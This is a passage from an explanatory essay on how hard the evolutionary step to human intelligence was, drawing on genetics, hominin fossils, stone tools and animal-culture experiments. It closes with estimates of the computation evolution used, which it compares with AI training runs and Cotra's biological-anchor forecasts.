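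None of these experiments produced an animal with anything like human abilities. Many of them made cells produce more of the gene's protein than cells in a human fetus do, so the size of the effects may be misleading. But they do show that a single gene can increase the number of neurons in a mammal's brain or slow the brain's development.

Duplications like these are not rare. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes* identifies 15 human-only genes that are especially active in fetal progenitors. Most arose from the copying of all or part of a gene. *Independent expansion, selection and hypervariability of the TBC1D3 gene family in humans* examines another group of genes that enlarges and folds the cortex of mice. This group multiplied separately in at least five primate lineages, so this source of larger brains was also available to animals that did not evolve human-level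 intelligence.

### The complete ape genomes

The first comparison of the human and chimpanzee genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences, or 1.2% of the DNA that researchers could line up. It missed much of the DNA that exists in several nearly identical copies, because researchers then read DNA in short fragments and could not tell which copy each one came from. Genes like NOTCH2NL are in these regions.

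Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all the gaps in the genome sequences of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. They found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another ape's. The range covers all the apes compared, so it does not mean that humans and chimpanzees differ by a quarter. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats around the middles and ends of chromosomes, which probably have little to do with intelligence.

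The number of identified DNA regions that changed unusually fast in the human line rose from 1,581 to 3,268. One of them lies in the gene ADCYAP1, which is less active in the part of the human cortex that controls speech and in the corresponding brain region of songbirds, which learn their songs. But the search for these regions simply counted mutations, so it also picked up places where DNA mutates quickly for no benefit. A separate search through 19,244 primate genes found only six that were largely restricted to humans, and gorillas also have one of those.

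The results from Yoo and colleagues therefore add to the possible genetic causes of human intelligence, most of which nobody has tested. The total number of genetic differences does not measure how hard human intelligence was to evolve, because chimpanzees have accumulated a similar number of mutations since the two lineages split without evolving it.

### 240,000 generations

If the two lines separated six million years ago and a generation lasted 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. Estimates from the new genomes date the split to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which gives 220,000 to 252,000 generations.

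This was more than enough time for the brain to triple in size. Tripling over 240,000 generations requires average growth of less than 0.0005% per generation. In the guppy experiment, two generations of breeding produced lines whose relative brain size differed by 9%, and *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that the number of neurons changed to match. Even if human brains did all their growing in a tenth of the available time, they grew hundreds of times more slowly than breeding can achieve.

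Time is a tighter limit on new and intricate designs. If half of all offspring go on to breed, natural selection adds roughly one bit of information per generation, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. Over 240,000 generations, that comes to 30 kilobytes for the whole body. Robert Worden argued along these lines in 1995 that human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most five kilobytes of genetic design information. He thought this was too little to specify a language faculty unless it relied heavily on abilities that primates already had. The physicist David MacKay later showed that selection can work much faster in species that reproduce sexually, because mixing the parents' genes lets it act on many of them at once. Worden's figure is therefore not a firm limit, but it is still hard to see how selection could have built a large and wholly new system in that time.

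The number of generations does not limit the effect of a single mutation or show that the right mutations were likely. A child has about 60 new mutations. With 10,000 breeding adults in each generation, our ancestors would have had about 144 billion new mutations since the split. The genome has about three billion letters, and each can change into any of three others, so every possible single-letter change would have occurred about 16 times on average.

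Most useful mutations still disappear by chance while they are rare. One that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, so 16 occurrences give it about a 28% chance of spreading at least once. If the human step depended on one particular change of this kind, a lineage like ours would usually have missed it in six million years. Two specific changes that were useful only together would have been far less likely. The chance that both ever appeared as new mutations in the same child is around one in ten million, although the odds would be better if the first could survive for a while on its own. The step was much more likely if many different mutations could have contributed to it, as seems to be true of brain size.

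### A design that scales

The neuron counts and the gene experiments fit the view that evolution produced the human brain largely by enlarging an ape's brain and slowing its development. This favours the idea that scale was the main thing animals lacked. Cantlon and Piantadosi draw a parallel with AI, noting that some neural networks perform above chance on certain tasks only once they have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned), and that adding computing power has often worked better than building in specialised knowledge.

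But evolution was enlarging a brain that already worked, and not every brain would have benefited as much from growing. Rodent brains gain relatively few neurons as they get larger, and most of the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum. The properties that made an ape's cortex worth enlarging took more than 500 million years to evolve. If engineers have found a design with similar properties, making it larger may greatly improve it, but the human example is no reason to expect scale to make up for a design that lacks them.

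A larger brain could also have been easy to produce and still rare, because an animal has to feed its neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other apes from having more neurons, and that our ancestors somehow escaped this limit. Mutations that add neurons explain how the brain could grow, but to explain why it grew in only one lineage of apes, we also need to know what made the extra neurons worth the energy they used.

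## What fossils, tools and experiments say about culture

Humans rely on cumulative culture, knowledge such as science that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it. The gap between humans and apes may therefore come largely from what people learn from one another. If so, the step from ape to human intelligence may have needed only a modest change in the brain.

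Fossil skulls show when brains grew, and stone tools give some idea of what their makers could do. The two records match rather poorly. If tools had improved in step with brain size, that would suggest individual minds were responsible for the improvement.

### Brain volumes

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The brain fills most of the skull, so researchers can estimate its volume from a fossil braincase. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives the table's figure for the earliest hominins. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the figures for *Australopithecus*, Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and the two small-brained species at the bottom. The rest are common estimates.

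| Hominin | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | About 4 to 2 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | About 2.4 to 1.6 million years ago | About 600 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | About 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | About 550 to 1,250 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | About 700,000 to 200,000 years ago | About 1,200 ml |
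| Neanderthals | About 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | From about 300,000 years ago | 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | About 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |

Our ancestors' brains grew by only about 100 ml in the first few million years after the split from the chimpanzee lineage, and then by about 1,000 ml in the last two and a half million. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from an Indonesian island, made stone tools with a brain about as large as a chimpanzee's, so brain size alone is a poor guide to behaviour.

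Palaeontologists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew gradually or in bursts as new species appeared. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses brain volumes from 285 fossils to separate growth within each species from differences between species. Experts disagree about the dates and classification of many fossils, so the team ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible choices. Relative to body weight, brains grew within species over time, and the appearance of new species did not explain the increase. Growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

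The body weights are a weak point because 184 of the 285 fossils had no estimate of their own, so the team filled in the missing values from other specimens. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also interprets the fossils differently, describing long periods in which brains hardly grew, both in particular regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia. It considers this pattern hard to reconcile with steady growth driven by social life.

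Researchers agree more that hominin brain evolution accelerated. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared several statistical models of how far hominin brains departed from the size expected of a primate. Models with accelerating change fitted much better than random drift. Adding a steady trend towards larger brains improved the fit only slightly.

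If Püschel and colleagues are right, ordinary selection within populations could have enlarged the brain without a rare leap, as long as each small increase was worth the extra energy it required. But fossil braincases show little about the brain's wiring, where a rarer change could have happened.

### Growth in separate lines

Brains grew larger in parallel in several hominin lines. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* descend from a common ancestor that lived at least 500,000 years ago and probably had a brain of about 1,200 ml or less. Brains then grew in both lines. In Java, where *Homo erectus* lived for more than a million years, its brain grew from about 900 ml to about 1,150 ml.

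This is the nearest thing to a second case of the human step. A change that happens independently in two lineages is unlikely to be hard in Carter's sense. Once a hominin walked upright, used tools and had a brain of perhaps 900 ml, further brain growth seems to have been fairly likely. Within the last ten million years, relative brain size increased even faster in some dolphin lineages than in hominins.

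However, the hominin lines were not fully independent. They inherited the same body and much the same way of life, and Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* interbred, so some of the relevant genes may have passed between them. Their parallel brain growth also provides no evidence about how the enlargement began more than two million years ago, and it may have begun only once.

Nobody knows whether Neanderthals would have developed science. Neither they nor our own species had done so by the time Neanderthals disappeared 40,000 years ago.

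### Three million years of stone tools

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that hominins began making flaked stone tools earlier, about 3.9 million years ago, though the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated uncertainty.

Early toolmakers struck one stone with another to break off sharp flakes. Archaeologists call the best-known tools of this kind Oldowan. About 1.8 million years ago hominins began to make Acheulean hand axes, which are shaped on both sides and often look like large teardrops. They were still making them more than a million years later. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago the largest hominin brains roughly doubled in size, but stone tools changed very little.

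*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill of making stone tools. This could mean that every generation taught the next, or that the skill was easy to reinvent. In one experiment, researchers gave 28 people stones and a puzzle that required a cutting tool, without showing them how to make one. The 25 who knew nothing about the techniques beforehand worked out the basic methods of early toolmaking on their own.

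Modern people have much larger brains than the first toolmakers and have used knives all their lives, so this experiment may make the task look too easy. Chimpanzees find it much harder. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports on tests of four chimpanzees under six conditions with different kinds of help from people, and none learned to flake stone. Four animals are too few to show that no chimpanzee could learn, but the first toolmakers may already have needed some ability that apes lack.

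Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when tools became too complex for one person to invent. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. For comparison, they used the tools of other primates, the work of people with no experience of shaping stone, and experiments in which flakes were struck at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports the results:

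| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The earliest tools needed no more steps than the comparison cases, which needed between 1 and 6. Hand axes and other tools of the middle period needed slightly more. After about 600,000 years ago, tools for the first time clearly went beyond what people seem able to achieve without building on earlier inventions. In this later period, hominins also began to use hearths regularly and to fix stone blades to handles. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people could hardly learn to make such composite tools just by watching, because the work includes preparing several parts and an adhesive.

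The number of steps is an imperfect measure, because one difficult step may be harder to discover than five obvious ones. Long before 600,000 years ago, hominins may also have had complex skills with wood, plants or food that left no trace. The evidence that cumulative culture existed by that date is therefore stronger than the evidence that it began then.

Hominin brains were already two to three times the size of an ape's before tools showed clear signs of cumulative culture. Either larger brains were first useful for something else, or most of the evidence of the culture that favoured them has rotted away.

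### The wait for farming

*Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed. Brain growth does not explain the change, because farming, writing and science all came after brain size peaked. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, brains were largest in the late Old Stone Age, averaging 1,499 ml, and have shrunk since.

A later change in the brain's wiring could still have been responsible. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls are longer and lower than ours, which suggests that the brain's shape kept evolving. But the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other populations well over 100,000 years ago, and children from every living population can learn to read and do science. So the necessary abilities are probably at least that old, unless the genes for them spread later through interbreeding.

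Events after the Ice Age also suggest that the brain did not cause the delay. People began to farm independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, all within several thousand years. The peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Asia for more than 10,000 years, and they also invented writing independently. Many researchers think the warmer and more stable climate made farming worthwhile. Whatever the cause, farming was not a hard step for people who already had modern brains, a large store of knowledge and a suitable climate.

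### Apes and young children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a suitable tool. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
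|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans are specialised from childhood for learning from other people, rather than simply being more intelligent in general. They argued that this lets children acquire the rest of their abilities from their culture.

The social tasks were probably less fair to the apes, since the experimenters were human. Equal scores on the physical tasks do not mean that adult humans and apes reason equally well about objects, because the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them.

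Tests on other animals raise a different doubt, about whether the tasks are sensitive enough. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well overall as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported a similar result with tasks adapted for ravens. These animals may be about equally clever, or the tasks may be too simple to reveal differences that matter. If the tasks are too simple, they could also miss a difference between apes and children in reasoning about objects.

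Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) more directly tested the ability to build on earlier solutions. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which depended on the one before. Sliding a door gave access to a small reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best one.

In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children had reached the last stage after two and a half hours. Only one of the 33 chimpanzees got that far in more than 30 hours, and none of the 22 capuchins did in 53 hours. The children told and showed each other what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did little of this.

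The children's advantage may not have been entirely social. Three- and four-year-olds will often have played with buttons and dials before, and the ones who received the most help may already have been more capable or more interested. But young children are poor at inventing solutions alone. Sarah Beck and colleagues (2011) gave children a version of the task that Betty the crow had solved, in which they could bend a pipe cleaner into a hook. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to think of making a hook, though even the youngest could easily make one after a demonstration.

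### Tasks too hard to invent alone

Two studies from March 2024 cast doubt on the claim, made by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have discovered for themselves. If the claim is right, copying could be the ability that apes lacked.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put boxes of peanuts in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside, and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although they tried hard enough to break the lid off the box in each group. The researchers then trained one female from each group. Over the next two months, 14 others learned the method after seeing it work at least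 nine times.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, ran a similar experiment with bees. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. No bee in three colonies solved the puzzle without a demonstrator, even though one colony had access to closed boxes for 72 hours over 24 days. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones, and five learned to open the box.

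An outside researcher told *Scientific American* that the two studies gave "convincing evidence" of learning beyond what an animal could invent alone. But it is difficult to show that an animal could not have invented something alone. Three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life, and Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might solve the box. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually discovered most of the methods that researchers had expected them to copy.

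It is also unclear what the animals learned from the demonstrators. All five successful bees had followed partners that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners made two separate pushes succeeded. A bee that followed closely could make the right movement itself and then receive a reward, so it may have learned by ordinary trial and error. The bee experiment therefore does not refute Sutton's claim, in the interview with Patel, that imitation is not a basic form of animal learning. One chimpanzee watched 406 successful attempts without learning the method. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees that succeeded copied the technique itself or only learned which objects mattered.

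The most important objection is that no chimpanzee or bee improved on the skill it had learned. Humans designed the solutions and trained the first animals to use them. The experiments may show that animals can learn a skill from others that they would not have invented, but cumulative culture also requires individuals to improve those skills.

Wild chimpanzees show signs of cumulative culture. Some open a beehive with one tool, break into the inner chamber with another and collect the honey with a third. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues compared the spread of such techniques with genetic evidence of migration between populations. They mapped 15 ways of finding food, according to *Scientific American*, from simple ones that use no tool to those that need a whole set. Populations that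 shared the most complex techniques tended to be linked by migration, while the simple techniques showed no such pattern. We would expect this if chimpanzees can invent the simple techniques anywhere but rarely invent the complex ones. Gunasekaram and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have cumulative culture but that it never got beyond an early stage.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture differs from animal culture in being able to keep developing without an obvious limit. They accept that animals can copy faithfully and that their traditions can build up. Humpback whale songs, for example, become more complex as they spread (Arizona State University, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). This account describes the difference well but does not yet explain what caused it.

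### Henrich's account

Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist Patel cited on seal hunting, argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that past a certain threshold, culture and brains drive each other's growth. Once a group has useful knowledge, individuals who learn well from others survive better, so selection favours larger brains and longer childhoods. Better learners preserve more knowledge and add to it, which makes learning even more valuable.

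Henrich supports this with cases in which intelligent adults lacked the cultural knowledge they needed. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. Local people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is toxic unless carefully prepared. The explorers ate it without preparing it properly and starved, although they had human brains and a strong motive to solve the problem.

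A simple calculation shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a group has K skills. Each generation keeps a fraction f of them, invents a new skills from scratch, and derives b more from each skill it inherited. The next generation then has

(f + b) × K + a

skills. If f + b is below 1, the total levels off at a / (1 − f − b). With one new skill from scratch per generation, f = 0.9 and b = 0.09, it levels off at 100 skills. If b rises to 0.11, there is no limit. The total eventually grows by about 1% per generation, and so doubles roughly every 1,700 years.

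Real cultures are much more complicated, but the example shows how slightly better learning could allow a tradition to keep growing when it would otherwise have stopped. The limit could also disappear without any change in the brain, for example if groups became larger or met more often and so lost fewer skills. Henrich thinks the reverse happened in Tasmania, where rising seas isolated a few thousand people, who later had far simpler tools than mainland Australians. Some archaeologists reply that Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed.

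The accelerating brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found is compatible with Henrich's account, as they note. But competition between increasingly clever rivals could produce the same acceleration, so the finding is not specific evidence for Henrich's account.

### Better reasoning first

The rival view is that individuals became better at reasoning first, and cumulative culture followed. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum Led to the Origins of Stone Tools, Language, and Culture* proposes one version, in which changes to the cerebellum helped hominins predict the results of their actions. Few researchers give the cerebellum such a central role, but the general idea that better reasoning came first has better support.

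The fossil record favours this view, since most of the growth in brain size came before the first clear signs of cumulative culture. Some comparisons between living primates also favour it. *Reading wild minds* tested seven species of primate in simple competitive games against people and estimated how well each anticipated its opponent. Species with larger brains did better, but those with larger social groups did not. Humans did much better than the great apes. If social life had been the main cause of better social reasoning, group size should probably have mattered, although it is a crude measure of how complicated an animal's relationships are.

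Apes raised by people provide stronger evidence. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never spoke, while Donald began to copy her food calls. Other apes have learned much more with symbols, but none has acquired more than a small part of human culture. Access to culture is therefore not enough, and something in the human brain makes much better use of it than an ape's brain does.

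This rules out an explanation based on culture alone. Henrich does not defend one, since his account includes a brain that selection has shaped for learning. The remaining disagreement is whether that brain is mainly better at learning from others or at thinking in general. Young children's failure to invent a hook favours learning from others, but their advantage over apes in learning to pick the odd object out, described in the previous section, favours general thinking. The two abilities also overlap, because a child who understands why a tool works will learn more from watching someone use it.

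### Where the difficulty lay

If culture explains most of what humans can do and apes cannot, the brain had to change less than we would guess from human achievements. The biological change may have been fairly small, which is consistent with [the limited genetic and neuronal differences](#) between humans and other apes.

That would not make the whole step likely. A brain specialised for learning from others uses energy from birth, but it is useful only if those others know something worth learning, and they will not know much until some of them have such brains. Henrich thinks unusual circumstances helped our ancestors past this obstacle. For example, predators on open ground forced them into larger groups, and shared childcare gave the young more adults to learn from. If cumulative culture needed several such circumstances at once, it could be very rare even if the change in the brain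 was easy.

The parallel growth of hominin brains does not show how rarely cumulative culture begins. Paige and Perreault's date for the first clearly cumulative tools may be earlier than the split between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Both lines could then have inherited the habit of building on earlier knowledge, in which case it began once and counts as one success. Good evidence that it began separately in another hominin, such as *Homo erectus* in Asia, would make the start of cumulative culture look much less improbable.

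Whether a coincidence started human culture matters less to engineers than to biologists. AI systems learn from text that people have already written, so the coincidence would not have to happen again.

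## How much computation evolution used, and whether engineers need as much

Engineers could try to create intelligence by repeating evolution on a computer, which wouldn't require them to understand how a mind works. They would simulate a population of animals, let the most capable ones reproduce with small random changes, and continue for as many generations as it took. Shulman and Bostrom treat this as a separate version of the evolutionary argument. It still assumes that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, but it depends on fast computers rather than on engineers' ingenuity.

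The argument therefore needs an estimate of how much computation evolution's search involved. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

### From insects to arithmetic

Shulman and Bostrom count only evolution since the first nervous systems, which leaves out nearly all the organisms that ever lived. About 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, compared with 10<sup>19</sup> insects. Shulman and Bostrom also count neurons rather than animals, because most of the computation in artificial evolution goes into testing candidates, and testing a simulated animal requires running its brain while it grows, learns and acts.

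A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons. If every insect had that many, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons in the world. This is probably too high, since most insects are smaller and may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals, which brings the total to 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time.

They then imagine replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. The simulation must run a billion times faster than life, so it needs a speed of

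10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × (FLOP/s per neuron).

The last figure depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The table shows the result for the kinds of model they mention.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to replay a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as single units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP/s |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s |
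| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | About 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP/s |
| Many separate compartments within each neuron | About 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | About 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a mistake, because the least computationally demanding model they describe gives 10<sup>34</sup>.

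The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would have reached about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s, the bottom of the published range, in a century, and 10<sup>34</sup> in another 20 years.

These figures are speeds, whereas AI researchers usually describe a training run by its total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so running for a year at speeds in the corrected range would take between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

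### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). To forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Nobody knew the requirement, so she used several "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might resemble it. The lowest, about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, started from the computation one human brain performs over part of a lifetime. The highest, the evolution anchor, covers all the computation nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

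Cotra estimated that the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor in that period was like a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at a time, each performing 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they performed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, or about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over the whole period. Large brains hardly affect this total. By her estimate, the modern world's seven billion people perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and people have existed for only a tiny fraction of those 600 million years.

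Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Using it to predict how much computation engineers will need means assuming that their methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and she thought they would probably be more efficient.

To turn each anchor into a date, she also had to forecast costs. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists her main assumptions. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it was a millionth of what it had been, and spending on one project could rise to 1% of the US economy. Better algorithms could also cut the evolution anchor to as little as 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, a 100,000-fold reduction.

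A rough calculation gives an idea of when that would become affordable. A report by Joseph Carlsmith for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) mentions an AI chip that cost about $10,000 and performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. If it ran constantly for three years, it would provide about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar. If the price fell by a factor of a million over 50 years, a dollar would buy 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One percent of the US economy was about $200 billion, and growth of 3% a year would more than quadruple that over the same period, so a project that spent 1% of the economy could buy nearly 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP by about 2070. Electricity costs and idle chips would delay this, but on these assumptions even the most demanding anchor might become affordable this century.

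Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarised her original result as a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2026, many forecasters expected it much sooner. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the difference mainly to algorithms. Cotra had expected effective training computation, which counts both better algorithms and more hardware, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, rather than the roughly 1.3 times she expected.

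Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on a study of image recognition. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Alexander replies that progress is usually faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

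When the forecaster John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later model based on Cotra's, the expected date moved to 2030. He corrected how fast computation grew but not how much of it AI would need, and nobody yet knows which of Cotra's anchors was closest.

### The human step by itself

The evolution anchor mostly measures the activity of small animals before there were any apes. The human step accounts for very little of it.

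As an illustration, suppose that ten million of our ancestors were alive at any given time during the last six million years, each with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Together they would have had 10<sup>18</sup> neurons, one ten-millionth of the 10<sup>25</sup> in all animals. Six million years is 0.6% of a billion years. Multiplying the two fractions gives 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so the human step would have accounted for less than a billionth of the total neural activity.

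The amount is still enormous in FLOP. Carlsmith's best guess is that a particular kind of brain model would need around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, though he warns that no single figure is the brain's true equivalent. At that rate, ten million brains running for six million years (about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds) would perform about 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP.

That is about one part in 50,000 of Cotra's total, much more than a billionth. Her method assigns a human neuron, which has thousands of connections, about 300 times as much computation as a worm neuron. She also assumes that fewer neurons were alive at a time, and over a shorter period.

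Ten million individuals is probably too many for most of the period, and early hominins had brains at most about a third the size of ours. With 100,000 individuals, the total falls to 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP even if their brains were as large as ours.

AI training runs are still far smaller. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a more recent but unofficial estimate of about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which probably include Anthropic's Mythos 5.

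| | Total computation |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | About 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Largest models of 2026, unofficial estimate | About 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Human step, illustrative | About 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | About 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected range | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP |

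On these figures, training the largest AI systems has already used about a thousand times as much computation as a person's brain performs in 30 years. But the human step used four billion times as much as training Grok 4, and about 1.5 billion times as much as the 2026 estimate.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continued, training runs would match the human step in about 13 years and the evolution anchor in about 20. This growth rate almost certainly can't last that long, because it comes partly from companies spending far more each year. Developers have also found other ways to improve their systems. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI used less computation for the initial training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor.

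### Why engineers may need less

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom, who draw partly on work by the AI researcher Shane Legg, describe several ways in which it was inefficient. The same fatal mutations keep recurring. When two mutations have similar effects, natural selection can't use the result of one to predict the result of the other. It also can't reach a better design when every small change from the current one makes an animal worse off. Legg suggested that engineers could avoid much of this inefficiency by selecting directly for performance on intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

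Nobody knows how much these advantages would reduce the computation needed. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An engineer would need a reduction of about nine orders of magnitude to copy the human step with today's training runs.

The way animals learn suggests that engineers could need far less computation than evolution used. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of each generation perform billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost, and only a slight change in which genes are common remains. Animals that teach their young are a partial exception, but most of the neural activity counted in the evolution anchor occurred in animals that don't.

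On the illustrative figures above, the human step used about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in each of its 240,000 generations, about 6,000 times as much as the largest AI training run. By the rough rule in the section on brains and genes, selection might have added one bit of genetic information per generation. Sexual reproduction can make selection much faster, but even a thousand bits per generation would be very little learning for so much computation. A neural network, by contrast, keeps what it learns, and developers can copy it and continue training it.

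The brain's complexity may also make the problem look harder than it is. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. Birds have feathers, hollow bones and wings that change shape as they flap. Engineers built aeroplanes without understanding most of this, once they had engines powerful enough to lift a much simpler design. Kokotajlo says our brains would look just as mysterious even if a simple neural network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI.

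Kokotajlo improves on Moravec's comparison with flight by explaining why an animal might be a misleading guide to how hard a machine is to build. His argument removes a reason for pessimism, but it does not show that a simple design for intelligence exists. Early aircraft builders could also tell at once whether a machine had left the ground, while AI researchers still disagree about which human abilities a system needs before it can do science independently.

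### Why engineers may need more

Estimates based on neurons leave out the animals' environment. A simulation of evolution also has to calculate the physics, weather, food and predators that already existed in nature.

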